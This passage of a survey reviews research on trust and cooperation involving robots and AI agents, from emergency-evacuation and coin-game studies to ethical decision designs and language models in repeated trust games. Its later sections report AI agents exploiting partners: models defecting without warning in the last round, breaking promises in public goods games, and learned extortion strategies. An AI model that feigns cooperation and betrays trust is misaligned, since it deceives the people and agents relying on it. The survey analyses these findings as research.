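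All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it perform poorly. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and only two of six people left by the way they had come in. In Marsh's model, poor guidance should lower the robot's perceived competence and raise the threshold for cooperation. Either the participants did not lower their opinion of the robot by much, or they did and followed it anyway.

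The result is a serious warning about emergency robots, but it doesn't show how much the participants trusted this one. They knew they were in a study and may have assumed the experimenters would not send them anywhere dangerous. Some may have trusted the university more than the robot. During the emergency, the experimenters could observe only whether participants followed the robot, and a frightened person with seconds to decide may follow any instruction.

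People can't test a robot while a building is on fire, so someone else has to test it beforehand. Outside emergencies, too, people who use systems without questioning them can make unsafe ones profitable, as in Bashir and colleagues' 2026 simulations.

### Entrusting coins to a robot

The coin entrustment game, which Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures trust and cooperation separately. Each of two players starts a round with 10 coins and entrusts between 1 and 10 of them to the other. After seeing these amounts, each player decides whether to keep the coins received or return them, and returned coins double in value. The number of coins a player entrusts measures trust, and whether the player returns the other's coins measures cooperation.

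In a single round, the player who receives the coins always earns more by keeping them. A player who entrusts x coins gains x if the other player returns them and loses x otherwise. A player who cares only about their expected score in that round should therefore entrust all 10 coins if the probability of return is above a half, and the minimum of 1 if it is below.

In *Trust and Cooperation in Human-Robot Decision Making*, Wu, Paeng and colleagues (2016) had about 230 people play 16 rounds online. They told some that the opponent was a human and others that it was a robot, but everyone played against the same program. It returned the coins unless the player had kept the program's coins twice in a row. If it had not kept any coins before round 8, it kept them in that round.

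Both groups entrusted 5.0 coins on average at first. Just before round 8, the average had risen to 7.2 coins for a supposed robot and 6.8 for a supposed human. People returned the coins about equally often in both groups. A shorter report on the experiment, *Human-Robot Trust and Cooperation Through a Game Theoretic Framework* (Paeng, Wu and Boerkoel, 2016), adds that after the betrayal people tended to regain trust in robots but not in humans.

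Both papers conclude that people trusted robots more than humans across all the rounds. But the statistical test they report looks like a test of whether the difference between the groups changed from round to round, so it is better evidence for a growing gap than for a constant one. The opponents presented as human also paused between moves as if thinking, while the robots answered at once, so the two groups differed in more than what they believed about their opponent.

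Another possible explanation is that the players had different motives. Those who faced a robot mostly said they wanted to earn as many coins as possible, while those who faced a human mostly wanted to beat their opponent. A player who wants to win by the largest margin gains x if the other player returns the coins, but loses 2x if not, because the opponent's score also rises by x. This player should entrust coins only if the probability of their return is above 2/3, rather than the 1/2 needed by a player who wants to earn the most coins. People could therefore entrust fewer coins to a human even if they thought humans and robots equally likely to return them. Although the game separates trust from the decision to return coins, it doesn't show whether a player entrusted few coins because of low trust or rivalry.

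Measuring trust by reduced monitoring, as Perret and colleagues proposed in 2025, would avoid part of this problem. In the coin game, players find out for free whether their opponent returned the coins, so they have no monitoring to reduce. An experimenter could charge players a coin to find out, and compare how soon they stop paying against robot and human opponents.

### Predicting trust from payoffs

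Razin and Feigh asked whether the payoffs of a situation predict who will trust. They used interdependence theory, which the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley developed to describe how much control each player has over the outcomes. In one example, a driver can trust an autonomous car or drive manually:

| | Car would work | Car would fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust the car** | 50 | −100 |
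| **Drive manually** | −50 | 30 |

The −50 is for a driver who has an accident and regrets not trusting the car, and the 30 is for one who is glad to have avoided a faulty car. Trusting the car is worse than driving by 15, averaged over whether the car works or is faulty. This difference measures the driver's control over their own outcome. A working car is better for the driver than a faulty one by 35, averaged over the driver's two choices, and this measures the car's control over the driver's outcome. The driver gets 115 more on average when the choice matches the car's reliability than when it does not.

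Razin and Feigh combine the first two numbers in a trust index adapted from the psychologist John Gottman:

1/2 + (−15)/(2 × 35) = 0.29.

An index below 0.5 means that the driver's own control favours not trusting, so the incentive that the car provides has to outweigh this.

In most trust games, the trustor gets the same payoff for staying out whatever the trustee would have done. The index then equals G/(L + G), which is one minus Coleman's threshold. For example, in the game with payoffs of 10, 15, 8 and 22, the threshold is 2/7 and the index is 5/7. A high index means that trusting has a higher expected payoff than staying out even if the trustee is fairly unlikely to honour trust.

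The first test used existing data from a competition in which 116 students played 240 games. Razin and Feigh kept the 106 games that met their definition of trust, which did not require the trustee to be tempted to betray trust. The game-theoretic prediction, which assumes that both players are selfish and that the trustor expects this, explained 75 per cent of the variance in how often trustors trusted. Models using the interdependence measures predicted trust more accurately. The best predictors were the trust index and how much the trustee would gain by honouring trust.

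Coleman's formula implies roughly this result too, although Razin and Feigh present it as a success for interdependence over game theory. The index reflects how likely the trustee must be to honour trust for trusting to be worthwhile, and the trustee's incentives help the trustor to estimate how likely the trustee actually is to do so. The result is evidence against the assumption that trustors are certain of facing a selfish trustee, but not against expected-utility maximisation.

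The prediction that trustees would act selfishly explained almost 98 per cent of the variance in their behaviour, so their own payoffs predicted what they did in these games very well. But some of the games rewarded trustees for honouring trust, so this result doesn't mean that trustees always exploited trust when they were tempted to.

In the second test, 60 people recruited online each read eight scenarios, half involving humans and half machines. The scenarios included leaving luggage with a stranger and following a robot's guidance in a fire. Each had a payoff table and cast the participant as the trustor. In 7 of the 34 scenarios, the situation itself implied that the trustee would do better by honouring trust, which supports Castelfranchi and Falcone's view that temptation isn't essential to trust.

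The selfish prediction now explained only 56 per cent of the variance. A classifier using the interdependence measures alone matched every decision in the data, but a flexible enough classifier can do this by memorising the cases. All the methods did considerably worse on unseen decisions. The interdependence measures still beat most of the game-theoretic ones, which were barely better than chance. A simple decision tree based on the trustor's gain from coordination, the trustee's incentives and the trust index reached 70 per cent accuracy on the data.

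The models worked about equally well for humans and machines, which Razin and Feigh take as evidence that people trust both in much the same way. But most participants said they paid more attention to the payoff table than to the story. They may have treated a robot like a stranger because the two tables looked alike.

Outside an experiment, the trustor is not given the trustee's payoffs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' Bayesian Reciprocator (2025) has to infer what a partner values. Neither this model nor one that is given the payoffs distinguishes a partner that fails through incompetence from one that fails through ill will as clearly as Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory does.

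None of these trials tested that distinction directly. An experimenter could offer people two robots that fail equally often, one because it drops things and the other because its owner profits from the failure. If people trusted the two differently at the same odds and stakes, a single probability would not be enough to predict their behaviour. The experimenters also decided in advance when their robots and programs would fail, so the results can't show whether a robot that chooses for itself would honour people's trust.

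## Ethical theories as decision rules for robots

A robot that makes its own decisions needs a way to tell when it should not exploit someone. People learn this from their society's ethics, and in 2018 Kuipers proposed that robot designers should draw on the same source. Kuipers argues that a society gains resources through cooperation, that cooperation requires trust, and that ethics is one way a society teaches its members to be trustworthy. This reverses the usual view, in which ethics comes first and trust follows from good behaviour.

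### From ethics to resources

*Trust and Cooperation* describes two ways that trust produces resources. It lets chosen partners work together, as when one hunter chases an antelope towards another who has a spear. It also lets strangers count on each other to follow norms. For example, when people could drive anywhere on the road, they had to go slowly and still had jams and accidents. Once nearly everyone kept to one side, they could all travel faster and more safely.

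Even norms that seem to use up resources can fit this account. A duty to care for disabled people directs food to those who may be unable to produce any, but a hunter who trusts the group to look after him if he is injured will be more willing to join a dangerous hunt.

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives, returning favours and dividing resources fairly, and tested this against records of 60 societies. The records almost always mentioned these behaviours, and always favourably. This is good evidence that cooperation is part of morality, but Curry's group also holds that morality is nothing more than a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. The philosopher Allen Buchanan calls this the "Cooperation Dogma". Critics point to moral rules about sex, dead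 bodies and the treatment of cattle in India, which are hard to explain as aids to cooperation. Buchanan accepts that morality began as a way to cooperate, but argues that "some moralities are more than a collection of solutions to cooperation problems".

Kuipers agrees with Buchanan, acknowledging in 2023 that a society with plenty of trust and cooperation may still treat outsiders badly. In the film *Robot & Frank*, an eldercare robot helps its owner resume his career as a jewel thief because this keeps him active. The two cooperate well, at the expense of the people they rob. A robot can therefore deserve its partner's trust without behaving ethically.

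### Three theories and their computational forms

A robot among people must make some moral decisions immediately, in situations too varied to cover with a short list of conditions, and it should get better at these decisions with experience. Kuipers thinks each of the main ethical theories helps with part of this task, and he matches each theory to a method from AI.

A robot can apply utilitarianism by maximising expected utility, with everyone's welfare as the utility. Such a robot never harms others merely because it or its owner would gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it stays silent whatever its partner does, because staying silent reduces the total time in jail by two years.

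A utilitarian robot is less dependable as a trustee. In the trust game with payoffs of 10, 15, 8 and 22, exploiting trust leaves the players' total unchanged, so the robot is indifferent between honouring trust and exploiting it. If it knew of a stranger who needed the money more than the trustor did, it would exploit the trustor and give the stranger the proceeds. It might refrain if it also counted the damage to future trust, but it would then have to estimate that damage.

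Calculation also takes more time than a car has when a child runs into the road. Kuipers compares such calculation to decision analysis in medicine, where an analyst lists the possible outcomes, searches the literature for probabilities, interviews the patient about values and checks how much the answer depends on each estimate.

Utilitarian reasoning can also justify sacrificing one person for others, which makes people wary of those who use it. In the footbridge dilemma, pushing a man off a bridge to his death would save five people from a runaway trolley. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reviews experiments in which people trusted someone who refused to push more than someone who would push. The difference appeared in ratings and in a trust game, and a study in 22 countries confirmed the general pattern. People may think a utilitarian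 cares less about them, or may find one harder to predict. In one experiment, they were less distrustful of a utilitarian who had found the decision very difficult.

Deontology, the theory of duties, corresponds to rules and constraints, which computers can apply quickly. Rules are also easy to explain. A trustor who knows that a robot never keeps money entrusted to it does not have to work out what the robot would gain by keeping it.

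Rules have exceptions, and they can conflict. In Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*, a robot has orders to fetch fuel from a dangerous place. One law requires it to obey and another to protect itself, so it runs in circles around the fuel. It stops only when a man walks into danger, because protecting people overrides both laws. A robot must also recognise the things its rules mention, since a robot that cannot tell who is a combatant cannot reliably follow a rule against shooting non-combatants.

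Virtue ethics holds that people become good through practice and by following good examples. Kuipers matches it to case-based reasoning, in which a program stores past situations, finds the ones most like the present and adapts what worked then. With enough cases, a program can follow a boundary between right and wrong that is too irregular for a simple rule. But a robot that learned from a dishonest car dealer would learn to sell bad cars. It can also go wrong by choosing a case that looks similar but differs in an important detail.

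### Kuipers's hybrid design

Kuipers's solution is to use all three methods, at different speeds. The basic unit of knowledge is a case, written

⟨S, A, S′, v⟩,

where S is a situation, A the action taken, S′ the situation that resulted and v an evaluation, such as good or bad. A case can be as detailed as a robot's own memory of a killing or as brief as the story of Cain and Abel. With almost all the detail removed, it becomes the rule "Thou shalt not kill". A brief case matches more situations, but is worse at distinguishing between those that call for different judgements.

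The fastest process retrieves stored cases. Suppose a robot sees two people quarrelling. It retrieves a fight in which one person killed the other, labelled "bad", and an argument that ended in agreement, labelled "good". The robot rules out killing and tries to bring about an agreement. It might first separate the two people to make the situation more like the argument than the fight.

Afterwards, the robot has time to review what it did using a utilitarian calculation. It considers the consequences for everyone, assigns a value to v and stores the new case. It also explains its decision to others, who may correct it or learn from it.

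The slowest process turns groups of similar cases into rules. The robot looks for the features that separate the good cases from the bad ones and discards the other features. It can then apply the rule quickly in situations that don't closely resemble any single case.

The review is the weakest part of this design. If v depends only on the result, a car that overtakes on a blind bend and happens to meet nobody will store the case as good. The review must therefore evaluate the risk the car took, which requires estimating probabilities. If v measures only total welfare, a trustee that takes 22 and leaves the trustor with 8 has done nothing wrong. The designer must either count broken trust as a harm in itself, much as Kuipers did when he changed the prisoners' payoffs, or have the robot estimate the later effects. Kuipers leaves open whether a program can compute v, and whether descriptions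 of "before" and "after" are enough for moral judgement.

### Slowing down before the dilemma

The Moral Machine, an online survey, asked people what a self-driving car should do if it could avoid killing pedestrians only by crashing and killing its passengers. Kuipers calls this the Deadly Dilemma. Either choice would damage trust, because the public would not want cars that run people over to protect those inside, and few people would buy a car that might sacrifice its passengers.

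*Trust and Cooperation* objects that the scenario begins too late. The car could have slowed down before the emergency, at an "upstream decision point" such as where the road narrowed. Suppose a car is driving past a row of parked cars when a child steps out 12 metres ahead. The car takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | What happens if the car brakes | Time to travel 100 metres |
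|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 20.7 m | It reaches the child at about 40 km/h | 7.2 s |
| 30 km/h | 9.1 m | It stops about 3 m short | 12 s |

At 50 km/h the car must either hit the child or swerve into a barrier, but at 30 km/h it can stop in time. The lower speed adds only 4.8 seconds per 100 metres to a passenger's journey. Suppose that a collision would shorten the child's life by ten years on average, and that a second of the passenger's time counts as much as a second of the child's life. Slowing down is then worthwhile if the chance of a child stepping out on a given 100-metre stretch is above about one in 66 million.

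An expected-utility maximiser would therefore slow down if its model included the earlier decision. Kuipers's criticism of the model is more convincing here than it was for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the car did have an earlier choice and a model that omits it is inaccurate. A model of the prisoners that counts only years in jail is inaccurate only if they care about something else.

The hybrid design lets the car learn this. When a ball bounces into the street, the car retrieves a case in which a child ran after a ball, and brakes. After a near miss beside parked cars, the review finds the point where the car could have slowed down and records that keeping up its speed there was a bad choice. Similar cases involving hedges and buses eventually lead to a rule that the car should drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. Kuipers points out that near misses are far more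 common than deadly dilemmas, so a car has many more chances to learn from them. If many cars share the same cases, good driving by one is evidence that the others can be trusted, but one badly labelled case could affect them all.

Kuipers thinks designers should concentrate on avoiding the dilemma because neither choice is good once it occurs. This is a sensible priority, but careful driving cannot rule out the dilemma completely. Brakes sometimes fail, and the car still has to do something when they do.

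### Learned virtue or traceable decisions

According to Kuipers, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen surveyed earlier work on robot ethics and concluded that rules and utilitarian calculation are either too simple to capture human moral intuitions or too complex to compute. They preferred virtue ethics because designers can specify a virtue, such as honesty, and let the robot learn from experience what that virtue requires.

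Scheutz and Arnold (2016), in *Feats without Heroes*, think designers should ask which action is best rather than what virtues a robot should have. They call for a "computationally explicit, trackable means of decision-making" so that people can find out why a robot acted as it did. Their norms specify whether an action or state of affairs is obligatory or permitted in a given context.

In one of Scheutz and Arnold's examples, a care-home resident in severe pain asks a robot for a painkiller a few hours early. The doctor has said that this would do no harm but has not authorised it, and will be away for two hours. One norm forbids an action, giving medicine without the doctor's consent. Another requires a state, keeping the resident out of extreme distress, which the robot may be able to achieve in other ways, such as by comforting the resident. If both norms are explicit, an inspector can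 see which the robot put first. But Scheutz and Arnold leave others to decide which norms to include and how to rank them.

Kuipers objects that Scheutz and Arnold underestimate the complexity of the world and the need to learn useful abstractions. This is a fair criticism of the norms, since a robot must somehow learn to recognise "extreme distress". But the two sides are closer than Kuipers suggests. He describes Scheutz and Arnold as wanting to base ethics on duties and utilitarianism, whereas they call their approach "neither simply deontic nor consequentialist" and accept that robots may need a good deal of machine learning. Kuipers wants robots to explain themselves, and a robot that uses cases can show people the case it followed, although this explains little if a neural network chose the case for reasons nobody can identify.

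Traceable decisions matter for trust because a trustee that only follows its incentives can look just like one that is committed to its word. Arnold and Scheutz argue that people may need to know what a system would have done in other circumstances as well as why it acted. People can learn both from an explicit rule, if the robot really follows it. In a later article, *Extended Norms* (2022), Arnold and Scheutz suggest that neither learning people's preferences from data nor adding explicit norms may be enough where robots and people work together.

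### Blame for robots and for people

People may want a robot to act differently from a person. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, asked 316 people in two online experiments to judge a human or a robot that could save four people by sacrificing one. According to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, people found the sacrifice more permissible for a robot, and far fewer thought it wrong when a robot made it. They blamed a human much more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot about equally for either.

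Kuipers reports a sharper contrast, in which people blamed robots for not making the utilitarian choice and humans for making it. Later work fits this description better. In three further studies reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found that people blamed robots more for doing nothing than for acting, and humans more for acting. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, reports similar patterns of blame in the United States and Japan. But another study by Komatsu and colleagues found no difference in how wrong people judged the choices of humans and robots to be.

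People do not always want robots to be utilitarian. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants about rescues after an accident. People thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim than of one that saved two people who had caused the accident.

Blame for a single choice is also a poor guide to trust, which concerns what an agent will do next. In four studies with 2,604 people, Myers and Everett found that people expected AI moral advisers to be utilitarian, but were more averse to advisers, whether human or AI, that gave utilitarian advice. Even people who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser. A designer who made a robot utilitarian to avoid blame might therefore make people trust it less. The effect may depend on the dilemma, though. Myers and Everett mention an experiment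 in which both self-driving cars and humans were trusted more when they saved more lives by diverting the danger, without pushing anyone.

### Rules and cases in working systems

Engineers have made the most progress with explicit rules. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with their exercises and diet. A separate program watches the robot and changes its behaviour when a rule requires it. Each rule has a default and may have a series of exceptions, with later exceptions overriding earlier ones. One rule covers a patient who has stopped exercising:

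- By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise.
- If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages the patient instead.
- If it has already encouraged the patient, it asks what the patient would like to do.
- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and calls a nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues intend the robot to check for physical problems only after it has encouraged the patient, so that it doesn't mistake a lack of motivation for an injury. They leave severe problems to the robot's main program, so even a rule with three exceptions doesn't handle emergencies by itself. In simulation and on a real robot, the program enforced the rules with negligible delay, and people could easily add or remove rules. These tests measured compliance and speed, not whether patients trusted the robot more.

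Other designs combine rules with learning or cases. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds a module of ranked moral rules to an agent that learns from rewards. The module derives the agent's obligations from the relevant facts, and other components are meant to guarantee that the agent meets them. This design is close to what Scheutz and Arnold asked for. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) cites an eldercare robot, built in virtual and physical versions, whose principles are supported by cases.

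Language models have since made it possible to give robots rules in ordinary English. Developers already train AI models using a written list of principles, often called a constitution. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to the principles, and the results become training data. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) instead put a constitution into the instructions of a model that controls a robot.

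AI models wrote many of the rules from examples. They started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices, added a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table, and then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules to prevent the bad ones. Whether an action was right could depend on the context. For example, picking up the chainsaw might suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing the table. This resembles Kuipers's step from cases to rules, except that the cases are imaginary and the robot does not learn from the results of its own actions.

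A model's judgements about which actions were undesirable matched people's 84.3 per cent of the time when it used the best generated constitution, more often than when it used a human-written one or none. Automatic revision raised agreement under another constitution from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. Even the best constitution left about one disagreement in every six judgements, too many for a robot to rely on constitutional checks alone. Sermanet and colleagues also found that short, general constitutions depend more on the underlying model being well aligned, while long, detailed ones work better if someone has tampered with the model. People can read and amend a constitution, but its text doesn't show how the model interpreted it to reach a decision.

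The choice between rules and cases also arises in work on AI models. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes researchers who want to guide models with a collection of cases, much as lawyers reason from precedent. They argue that cases are a better basis than general principles or training on people's ratings of answers, because people can often agree about a particular case when they cannot agree on a principle. A collection of cases also gives a model more specific guidance than a short list of principles.

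Learned virtue is at a much earlier stage. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes that agents acquire stable dispositions by learning from imperfect examples in groups, while keeping conflicting values separate instead of adding them into one reward. It calls this a starting point and leaves open how to choose the virtues, revise them and account for cultural differences. None of these systems implements Kuipers's full design, which combines fast retrieval of cases, later review of the robot's own actions and the gradual formation of rules from them.

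## Learning systems and language models in trust games

The robot designers in the last section wrote rules, collected cases or drafted constitutions. In reinforcement learning, designers supply only a numerical reward, and the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring more of it. Few real systems come closer than these agents to maximising their own expected reward.

Such a learner can trust if the trustee's behaviour is fixed. In *Towards Machines that Trust*, Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023) trained a trustor in the investment game against a simulated trustee that returned a share of the tripled money with some probability and nothing otherwise. When the trustee returned half of the money half of the time, each dollar sent brought back an average of 75 cents (3 × 0.5 × 0.5), and the trustor learned to send nothing. When the trustee returned all of the money half of the time,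 each dollar brought back an average of $1.50, and the trustor learned to send its whole endowment. But the trustee had no reward of its own and could not learn to exploit the trustor.

### Why independent learners defect

Suppose two learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both start by choosing at random. Against a partner who cooperates half the time, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3, so both learn to defect more often. Defecting still earns more as cooperation declines, and they end up with 1 each.

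Repeating the game doesn't help at this stage. A partner who moves at random neither rewards cooperation nor punishes defection, so the learner never discovers that reciprocity could increase its payoff. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that researchers first observed that independently trained agents continuously defected in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma too.

Some researchers responded by changing the reward. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, list inequality aversion among the motives researchers have added to learners. Fehr and Schmidt's formula shows why this may not be enough. With these payoffs, a learner prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if β, its dislike of being ahead, is above 2/5. But if the partner cooperates only half of the time, cooperating is worth 1.5 − 2.5α, where α is the learner's dislike of being behind, and defecting is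 worth 3 − 2.5β. Cooperating is then better only if β exceeds α by more than 0.6, whereas Fehr and Schmidt assume that people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead. Two learners with humanlike weights would therefore still drift from random play into defection. A designer can choose other weights, but a learner with such a reward no longer maximises only its own payoff.

Another approach kept the reward the same and changed how agents learn. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy as if its partner's strategy were fixed. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which also calculates how a change in the agent's strategy would alter the partner's next learning step. A LOLA agent can therefore benefit from retaliating, because retaliation teaches the partner to cooperate. The researchers were surprised to find that LOLA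 agents learned to play Tit-for-Tat.

LOLA requires the partner's payoffs, learning rule and strategy parameters. It also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. Later methods, such as M-FOS in 2022, did not use an explicit model of the partner, but they relied on one agent learning slowly while the other learned fast.

### Learners that come to cooperate

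In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got reward-maximising learners to cooperate without any of this machinery. The learners played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas of 100 rounds, using a neural network that takes in the whole history of a match before each move. Each learner played half its matches against another learner and half against a simple program with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the learner which kind of partner it had. Learners trained this way came to cooperate with each other under both learning methods the researchers tried.

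Two control experiments show that both the mixture of partners and the absence of a description of each one mattered. Learners that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection, as did learners that met the full mixture but received a description of each partner at the start of the match.

A learner that doesn't know its partner's strategy has to infer from the partner's moves how best to respond. In a further experiment, Weis and colleagues froze one such learner and trained a second against it. The second learned the kind of extortion that Press and Dyson described, using the first learner's responsiveness to make it cooperate on unequal terms. When the researchers trained two extortioners against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. This pressure has little effect on a learner that already knows its partner's strategy, because it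 doesn't need to respond to the partner's moves.

These results suggest that learners maximising their own reward do not inevitably learn to defect, and they show one way for such learners to reach the cooperation that the folk theorem allows. However, the learners are not trustworthy in the narrow sense, because they cooperate only while their partners can respond. Weis and colleagues approximate an endless game with 100 rounds, which they consider adequate for their small networks. A more capable learner might count the rounds and defect in the last one.

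In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to discover a learning rule. The rule uses only an agent's own experience and payoffs, yet it had the highest average score in tournaments covering five games, against some methods that could inspect their partners. But when two copies of the rule trained together, the researchers rewarded each copy with the average of the two payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that average is 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if one defects and 1 if both do, so cooperating was the dominant strategy in that part of the training. The cooperation between copies is therefore weak evidence about agents that maximise only their own reward.

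### Checking as a measure of trust between models

A language model learns mainly by predicting text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The payoffs of a trust game usually reach it as words in a prompt, so nobody knows in advance what it will treat as its utility. An experimenter can still observe how much payoff it gives up to find out about a partner. Perret and colleagues proposed this measure of trust in their evolutionary model.

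In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) applied this idea to six language models in a survival game. Four agents each know the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the four answers together form a password. Three of the agents are copies of the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script that determines when its answer is wrong. Each agent can see who has endorsed an answer to another agent's puzzle, but not the answer itself.

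In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. An agent that escapes scores its remaining coins, and any other agent scores nothing. An agent therefore has to spend a coin to check D's answer, and may die if it doesn't.

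Some models are more cautious than others regardless of D's record, so Chen compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasons normally within a game but retains nothing from earlier games. If the version with memory checks less when D has always been right, the difference measures how much D's record increased the model's trust.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With memory, D always right | Change | With memory, D wrong in the first game only |
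|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

Four of the six models made about 60 to 85 per cent fewer checks. GPT-5.4-mini showed a smaller drop, which Chen reports as statistically significant in the main text but not in the appendix. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

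The last column leaves out the game in which D was wrong. One early failure by D kept Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks at about the level seen without memory, through ten games in which D was right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked no more than if D had never failed. GPT-5.1 aimed 7 per cent of its checks at D when it had no memory and 48 per cent after the failure, while the two Claude models kept spreading theirs across the whole team.

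Chen reports that trust recovered more slowly than it formed, and more slowly after failures close together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later aimed 57 per cent of its checks at D when D was wrong in the first two games, and 24 per cent when D was wrong in the first and fifth. These averages overstate the difference, because three of the nine games counted in the second case came before D's second failure, but the game-by-game results also show suspicion fading faster when the failures were spread out. The grouping of failures affected whom Sonnet checked more than how much it checked, since it made almost the same number of checks per game in both cases (2.13 and 2.11).

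Because Gemini 2.5 Flash never learned to trust, its agents earned less and survived less often than GPT-5.1's. When D was always right, Flash earned 0.86 coins per agent and GPT-5.1 earned 3.80. Across the games in which D sometimes failed, 44 per cent of Flash's agents survived, compared with 84 per cent of GPT-5.1's. Of the deaths among Flash's agents, 99 per cent occurred because nobody volunteered and 1 per cent because an agent volunteered a wrong password.

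This is good evidence that constant checking can be dangerous when delay is dangerous. It doesn't show that the least suspicious model is best in general, because the game penalises waiting and D was wrong in at most three of the eleven games. Flash may also have made bad decisions for reasons unrelated to trust. D never gained anything by being wrong, so in Mayer and colleagues' terms the experiment measures trust in a partner's ability, not in its integrity or benevolence.

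### Cooperation across developers and generations

In other experiments, the partner has a reason to defect. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games, including versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, public goods and trust games. Most games lasted ten rounds, a number given in the prompt. The models played similarly in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent.

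| Model | Overall cooperation | After partner cooperates | After partner defects | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round and in none in the tenth, so a partner that had seen nine cooperative rounds would have had no warning of the defection. An own-reward maximiser should play this way against Tit-for-Tat or grim trigger, and the pattern resembles the play of the selfish Row in the 1982 model of Kreps and colleagues.

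Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, because it often cooperated when nobody could punish it any more. A simpler explanation is that it ignored the approaching end of the game. It usually cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a partner defected. At those rates, it would cooperate in 57 per cent of last rounds if about 59 per cent of its partners had cooperated in the round before. Either way, it was more reliable than Gemini 3 Pro in the last round.

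Cooperation also changed between model generations. It fell from 50 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. A business that replaced its negotiating agent with the next version could therefore get one that cooperates much more or much less.

Some of the other comparisons are less reliable. Nine of the strongest models played only scripted opponents, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent, while the other 16 also played each other. A reciprocating model cooperates more when its opponents do, so the gap between Claude Haiku 4.5, at about 40 per cent, and the larger Claude models, at about 70 per cent, may come partly from differences in their opponents.

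*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares six models in a public goods game. Five copies of a model each had 20 tokens a round, and every token a player contributed returned 0.32 to each player. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o contributed in almost every round, but gave only about half their tokens. Grok 3 contributed in 16 per cent of rounds and Qwen Plus never did. When a manager could punish and reward players, and players could talk, Grok cooperated fully. Qwen kept breaking promises, though its cooperation rate rose to between 56 and 76 per cent.

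These rankings don't carry over well from one study to another. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time in Affonso's social dilemmas. Seyedin and colleagues report 96 per cent in one experiment and 55.5 per cent in another that appears to use the same conditions. Part of the difference between the two studies arises because Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation.

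### Longer memory and more reasoning

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a longer memory made reciprocity harder for language models in many cases. It should make reciprocity easier, or at least no harder, since Tit-for-Tat needs only the last round and a player can ignore the rest. The researchers had copies of seven openly available models play four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a trust game, for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. The prompt told the models to aim for long-term reward and stated the probability of another round, for example 99 per cent.

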